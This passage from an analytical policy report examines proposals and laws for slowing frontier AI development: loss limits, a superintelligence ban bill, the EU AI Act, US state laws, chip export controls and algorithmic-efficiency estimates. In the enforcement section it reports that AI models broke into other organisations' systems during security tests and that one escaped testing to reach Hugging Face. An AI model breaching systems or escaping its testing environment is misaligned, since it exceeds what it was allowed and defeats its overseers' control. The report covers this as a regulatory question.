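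Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. This is the biggest gap in a limit on pretraining loss, because a developer could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way.

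Developers could also cheat by raising a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, the worst possible score, on any test text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd way of cutting text into tokens. Auditors would need to inspect the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

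Better algorithms could also accumulate unused while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the algorithms, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues would still accept the limit, because the benefit of the extra time might outweigh the harm from a later jump, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress as well. They also want an independent party to judge compliance. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not said who would enforce its limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

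### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a far stricter bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to reach human performance.

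The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had opened and set its rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

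This proposal would change the decision to train more than any of the others, because no expected profit makes up for losing the whole company. During the pause, the size of the training run would not matter. The permanent ban would be harder to apply. "A broad range of tasks" could describe models that already exist or only much stronger ones, and a developer cannot be sure before training whether the ban will cover its model. Faced with a prison sentence, many developers would stay well below any plausible threshold. Supporters may welcome that, but it would also stop models that the ban was never meant to cover.

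The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Democrats have since done well in the November midterm elections, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight and could veto the bill. AI legislation has some support in both parties. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

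### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps new competitors out.

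AI rules differ in how much they would favor established developers. A compliance bill of $100 million would hardly affect Anthropic, but it would double the costs of a startup that spends $100 million a year. The June framework's financial test exempts most startups, though a newcomer would have to start paying just as it became big enough to compete at the frontier. A waiting period tends to preserve each developer's position relative to its competitors.

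A compute cap or a capability threshold helps the leader's rivals, at least at first, because the leader has to stop while they catch up. A company that only wanted to keep rivals away would be unwise to ask for one. But a leader with a large safety team might meet the conditions for resuming sooner than its rivals and move ahead again.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic wants too little regulation. Common Dreams reports his complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the draft that leaked in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei's November principles contradict the draft on both points, and he now says that getting as many of them as possible into law will be among his top priorities. Bullock does not believe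 this, and suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### Lost benefits and mistaken regulators

Slower progress also delays the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow down, and expects progress to seem fast anyway.

In an illustration with invented figures, advanced AI would bring $1 trillion of benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A 75-day delay would then cost about $205 billion in benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. People may find that easy to believe if they think safety researchers would use the time well, but not if they expect companies to use it to prepare a bigger run.

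A regulator may also block harmless models. Suppose 1 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly fails 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator would block nine dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones. With the figures from the $1 billion run, blocking the harmless models would cost society about $175 billion, but blocking the dangerous ones would prevent $900 billion of harm, so the test would be well worth having. If only 0.1 per cent of models were dangerous, the losses would be about the same but the test would prevent only $90 billion of harm, and society would be better off without it. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

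The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's essay discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. Published procedures, courts and several independent evaluators would reduce the risk of abuse, but a regulator that can act quickly in an emergency will always have some power it could misuse.

Officials may also approve too much. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because scientists cannot reliably tell whether a model will become dangerous. If regulators tried, companies could carry on as before with official approval. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements that an unwilling company could not game. Anthropic's answer in June was to have someone other than the companies assign the evaluators, which stops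 companies from choosing a lenient one but does not improve the tests.

### Are the limits too weak?

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing he proposed would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Casar responded to the essay by repeating his call for a ban. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic's trial 14-day wait even more harshly. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car, not just slow down a little.

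Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI could improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants from the law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But the delay would be that long only if developers made no progress while they waited and the dangerous level were six generations away. If it were two generations away, the longer waits would add four to six months.

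## Have existing rules slowed anyone down?

Waiting periods, capability limits and the ban on superintelligence are still proposals, but the European Union and three American states have laws on frontier models. The United States has also restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. A rule has slowed scaling if a developer trained a model later, or with less compute, than it otherwise would have. Extra paperwork does not count, and neither does a late release in one market, because the developer has trained the model anyway.

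There is little evidence on whether existing rules have slowed developers. Developers seldom publish the date and size of a training run, let alone a larger run they planned and then abandoned. The leading American developers all sell in both California and the EU, so researchers can't compare them with a similar company that the laws don't cover. Researchers can still look at what the laws allow officials to do, what compliance costs, what reasons developers give for delays, and whether spending on training has slowed.

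### What the laws on frontier models require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

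Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

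None of this amounts to a clear power to stop training. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But developers can sign the Act's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for that judgement themselves.

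California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. That is enough compute to train a model with about 900 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and it would cost about $225 million at the chip prices used earlier. The count includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to those stages.

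Most of the duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they look for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

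New York and Illinois copied most of this and added a condition on development. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains nearly the same sentence. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and the people officials should contact. Neither law makes filing depend on a safety test, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

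Illinois is also the first state to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed an adequate framework and made the required reports, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to train.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
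|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Main duties | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus yearly audits |
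| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop training | None stated; can restrict sales | None | Only if the developer has not filed its statement | Only if the developer has not filed its statement |

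The state laws could restrain training indirectly, because they let states fine a company that breaks its own safety framework. If the framework promised to pause training when a model reached a dangerous capability, a developer that carried on could be fined. But the developer can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this change, though there is no sign that it prompted it.

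Stricter versions of the existing rules failed to become law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a model until they could fully shut it down. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

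*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that New York's final law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, but the law does not give it the power to cap compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws now form a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models throughout the country. A developer would therefore gain little by moving an office out of one state.

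### Are the costs large enough to matter?

There is little published evidence on what frontier developers pay to comply. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Those figures are for a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of testing frontier models.

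Even at 100 times the top of that range, complying with the frontier rules would cost €33 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use. By the formula in the previous section, a rule would have to raise the cost of compute by about 7.6 per cent to delay each size of training run by a month. An increase of that size would have cost Anthropic about $900 million a year.

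The fines are also small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on all its compute in the third quarter, so California's maximum fine of $1 million would pay for 13 minutes. An EU fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, or 31 hours of compute. A fine based on 2026 revenue would be harder to ignore. It would be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months, but that would still equal only about nine days of compute.

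Losing access to the European market could cost a developer far more than a fine, because it would lose revenue there for as long as the restriction lasted and take longer to earn back the cost of the model. This could discourage a company from training a model it expected Europe to reject, though no developer has publicly given that as a reason for cancelling a training run.

### What enforcement has done so far

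The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler had found the supervisors very cooperative before that date.

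The first hard case concerns the summer's security tests, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

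Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so the companies may challenge this reading. Even if the Commission wins, it will gain authority over the consequences of a failed test, but not over the decision to train the model.

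On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office was still analysing answers to its first requests. Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and investigations as a possible later step, although several news outlets had already called this an investigation.

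The AI Office may also be too small to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

California's law has been in force for longer, since January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But it might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which has to involve death, injury, catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the break-in meets the last test.

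Spending does not appear to have slowed. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, a period in which the EU's duties and California's law both took effect. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. Spending might have risen even more without the laws, but any effect large enough to matter would have to be masked by one of the fastest expansions the industry has seen.

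### Have developers withheld models from Europe?

Several companies have delayed AI products in Europe and blamed regulation, but mostly privacy and competition rules. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. In 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time, the European authorities' main dispute with Meta was over its use of personal data.

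Meta and Apple had developed these products anyway, so the delays kept them from European customers but are not evidence that anyone trained a smaller model. One privacy dispute did affect training directly. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train its models on European users' public posts at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, and it did not start that training until May 2025. During the pause, Meta could still train on other text with as much compute as before.

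The companies behind the largest delays of 2026 did not cite existing laws as the reason. Anthropic said it held back Mythos because the model could find software flaws, and OpenAI cited internal safety concerns when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Fear of future regulation may still have influenced both companies.

### The revoked US order and the White House accord

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require developers to get permission to train, and few if any models had passed its threshold when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

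In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but NDTV Profit noted that nobody can enforce it in court. Two months later Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, and Amodei presented the decision as the company's own. The accord may make such delays easier to check, but it does not limit training.

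### What the GDPR suggests about investment

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has been in force since May 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies from July 2017 to September 2018. They used the American companies to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law, which assumes that investment in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

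Their 2018 working paper found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and that the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent. These large effects appeared within four months. But investors may only have postponed some deals until the rules became clearer. Any money that moved from Europe to America would also have widened the measured gap by raising investment in the comparison group.

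Rebecca Janssen and colleagues later studied apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones. Small developers probably found compliance harder to afford than large ones did, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

A similar fall is unlikely in frontier AI. For the startups in the venture study, new legal costs could decide whether an investment made sense, while the AI laws exempt most small developers and cost large ones little. The GDPR also restricted the data that many of these startups depended on. An AI law that restricted compute might have comparable effects, but none of the four laws in the table restricts it.

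### US controls on chips for China

American export controls are the clearest case of a government limiting the compute available to developers abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export AI chips to China if the chips were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another, and it normally refused them. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed just within the rules, and the government has changed the rules several times since.

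| Date | US decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips by speed and by the rate at which they exchange data | Blocks Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Removes the link-speed test | Blocks the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H100's peak speed |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory | Makes it harder for China to produce its own AI chips |
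| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Stops sales until the government changes course in July |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the H200 | Opens a legal route to a chip about as fast as the H100, with more memory |

Chinese developers have said that the chip controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

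These statements are close to the kind of evidence that is missing for the American and European laws, because the speakers describe smaller training runs and attribute them to a shortage of compute. The speakers may have had reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading Washington to relax the rules or excusing a weaker product. But the Financial Times also reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

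Estimates of computing capacity suggest the same. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI and other organisations found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their worldwide list of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may be more secretive. American companies also spend much more, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap. In February 2025 Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, less than Amazon's capital spending in 2024 alone.

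### Stockpiles, smuggling and efficient training

The controls took time to have an effect because Chinese companies already had chips and could buy more that the rules did not yet cover. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the first restrictions. Chinese companies could then buy H800s legally until October 2023, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

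The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is 70 per cent of the 200,000 chips that Epoch's Josh You thought a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need, but the smuggled chips were split among many buyers. The Financial Times found Chinese sellers charging about 50 per cent more than American prices for systems with Nvidia's B200 chips. By the earlier formula, a 50 per cent rise in the cost of compute would delay a training run of any given size by 5.6 months. The actual delay could be longer, since a company that needs 100,000 chips in one place may be unable to get them at any price.

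DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known evidence that the controls also made Chinese developers more efficient. The network has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic at lower precision, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication because the chip's links are slower. The model rivalled much more expensive ones, yet with 14.8 trillion training tokens, the shortcut formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'.

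DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, but this covered only the final training run, not the research before it or the purchase of the chips. Some of its methods had little to do with the controls. Developers everywhere want cheaper training, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time are older than the restrictions. The workaround for slow links between chips is the clearest response to American policy, because Nvidia had slowed those links to satisfy the 2022 rule.

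### Did the controls slow China or strengthen it?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had encouraged China to develop its own chips and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang is not neutral, but China's government has acted much as he describes. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, even after Washington allowed sales again, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. In April that year, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for self-reliance in AI and mastery of advanced chips, while acknowledging that China had gaps to close.

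The controls may have both slowed Chinese scaling and encouraged efficiency. Suppose a developer can get only a third of the chips it would have bought, and responds by making its training 50 per cent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. It can then do half as much training as it could have done without the controls. The controls would have backfired only if the extra efficiency had at least tripled what the developer could do with each chip, and DeepSeek's complaints about compute suggest that this has not happened.

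If the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, China might eventually have more compute than if it had kept buying from Nvidia. So far, there is better evidence that the controls have slowed training than that they will lead to this later gain.

The controls worked as well as they did because the United States could restrict a physical product that few companies make. They mostly burdened foreign developers and the chip industry. They therefore show that a government can limit training compute, but they are weaker evidence that a government would limit it for its own leading companies.

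### Limits on data centres

Governments have also restricted the buildings and electricity that AI needs, usually to protect the power grid. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions. Much of the new construction went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2021, when data centres already used a large share of the country's electricity. A December 2025 policy lets new Irish sites connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

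Texas matters more to frontier developers because many of them are building there. A 2025 state law requires new electricity users that need at least 75 megawatts to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, which helps officials remove duplicate projects from the queue. These users must also accept power cuts in an emergency. In August 2026 Texas went further and paused grid connections for data centres, with exceptions.

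A pause of this kind does little to slow training if the developer can build elsewhere or would have had to wait for power anyway. Exceptions for the largest projects weaken it most, because those projects are the most likely to house frontier training runs. Developers can also generate their own power, as Anthropic plans to do.

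## If training compute were limited, would capabilities stop growing?

Capabilities would probably keep growing, because developers have several ways to improve a model without a larger training run. DeepSeek relied on some of these methods when American export controls restricted its chips. How much a limit would slow developers depends on how quickly they can get more out of the same compute, and on whether that progress needs ever larger runs.

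### What a limit leaves open

Developers can design a better network or training method, and they can choose, clean or write better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad set of exam questions.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, also saves compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a language model called BERT and needed only about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the new model doesn't usually overtake its teacher. If nobody could train a stronger teacher, rivals could still use distillation to catch up with the best models, but it would do little to produce better ones.

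Developers can also let a model reason for longer. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, though each answer cost more. AI systems can also help researchers find more improvements of all these kinds.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Despite the name, most estimates of it also include gains from better data.

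In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They modified Hoffmann's formula for the loss so that the effective number of parameters and tokens grew with the calendar year, even if the real numbers stayed the same. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes pretraining nearly three times as efficient each year. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. This is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

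Language-modelling tests leave out much of what customers want, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability scale. To estimate how much of the improvement came from compute alone, they used three families of Llama models, since the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, frontier models each year needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. But the estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used, with one implying an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year and another about 20 times.

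The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. For each level of performance, the paper draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

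Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 38-test paper, argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up. He and MIRI's analyst both forecast that the compute required for one level of performance would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

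| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on 38 tests, mostly pretraining | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10× (a best guess) | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that already exists | About 20× (a best guess) | 2× to 200× |

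Only the first three rows are relevant to how fast the frontier would move under a freeze. MIRI's figure is relevant to how long a freeze would limit an ability to a few developers. If the compute needed for an ability fell 20-fold each year, one that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about nine months later, and many more companies could afford it.

### A freeze in numbers

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. If a government freezes training compute, effective compute still triples each year.

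Going from 15 to 3 sounds like a drop of four-fifths, but capability scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. The fairer comparison is therefore logarithmic:

share of the earlier pace = ln(efficiency growth) / ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)

If efficiency triples each year, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year before the freeze, then growth under the freeze would continue at ln(3)/ln(15), or about 41 per cent, of its earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in effective compute would take about 2.1 years, compared with about ten months before. These figures depend on the assumed rate of efficiency growth.

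| Efficiency growth per year | Share of the earlier pace | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20% | 5.7 years |
| 3× | 41% | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 53% | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 59% | 1 year |

Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation on their capability scale in 2025. Frontier models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimated that with training compute held fixed, models would improve by about 0.3 units a year, or 55 per cent of the earlier pace. Their range was 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18 to 91 per cent of that pace, so the slowdown could be anything from severe to hard to notice. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simply assumes that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress.

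### Do the gains depend on larger runs?

All of these figures assume efficiency would grow as fast under a freeze as it did while training runs were getting larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent improvements from a small network and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each less than doubled its efficiency. Together with the change from an older network design, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

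That is tiny compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team traced most of the difference to two changes that bring larger gains in larger runs. The more important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In small experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching one loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. By extrapolation, the team estimated that the switch brought a 352-fold gain for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. Hoffmann's better balance of parameters and data added another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains that the team could account for.

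Suppose an invention saves half the compute in a small training run and nine-tenths in a large one. A developer that moves from small runs to large ones will seem to have become five times more efficient, even if nobody has invented anything new. A freeze on training compute would end this kind of efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

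*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that efficiency grew by about 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. If a freeze on training compute ended its fivefold annual growth and cut efficiency growth from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, progress would fall to about 16 per cent of its earlier pace.

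Capabilities would probably keep growing if training runs were frozen at today's size. Developers could still discover methods that help only at that size, but they would miss those that need larger runs. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason would have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, so a freeze in 2019 might have kept developers from discovering one of the most useful methods of the following decade.

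The evidence on scale is also limited. Gundlach's largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the team extrapolated to runs up to 100,000 times larger. They relied on other people's estimates for data and did not study reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that inventions do not divide neatly into those that need scale and those that don't. It estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times in large runs, while multi-query attention saves nothing in training.

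### Can researchers replace compute?

Developers need compute to find improvements as well as to use them. If they could not get more compute, they might hire more researchers or use AI to design better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how well this would work.

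The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is close to zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gave an estimate for σ of 2.58.

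But as frontier models grow, realistic experiments need more compute too. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies had not switched to labour.

If labour and compute start out equally important and a company gets ten times as much labour but no more compute, its research effort rises about 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is zero.

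Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and could not say which version was right. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, because they had only one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

### How much could AI speed up the research?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier result inconclusive. They instead ask whether better models could keep efficiency growing if no other research input increased.

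In recent years, efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If that relationship holds, research effort must keep tripling for efficiency to do the same. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The group estimates that each point has lately made AI research about 9 per cent more productive, so seven points nearly double the effort. For progress to sustain itself, each point would have to add about 15 per cent, which would roughly triple the effort.

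The same figures show what might happen under a freeze.

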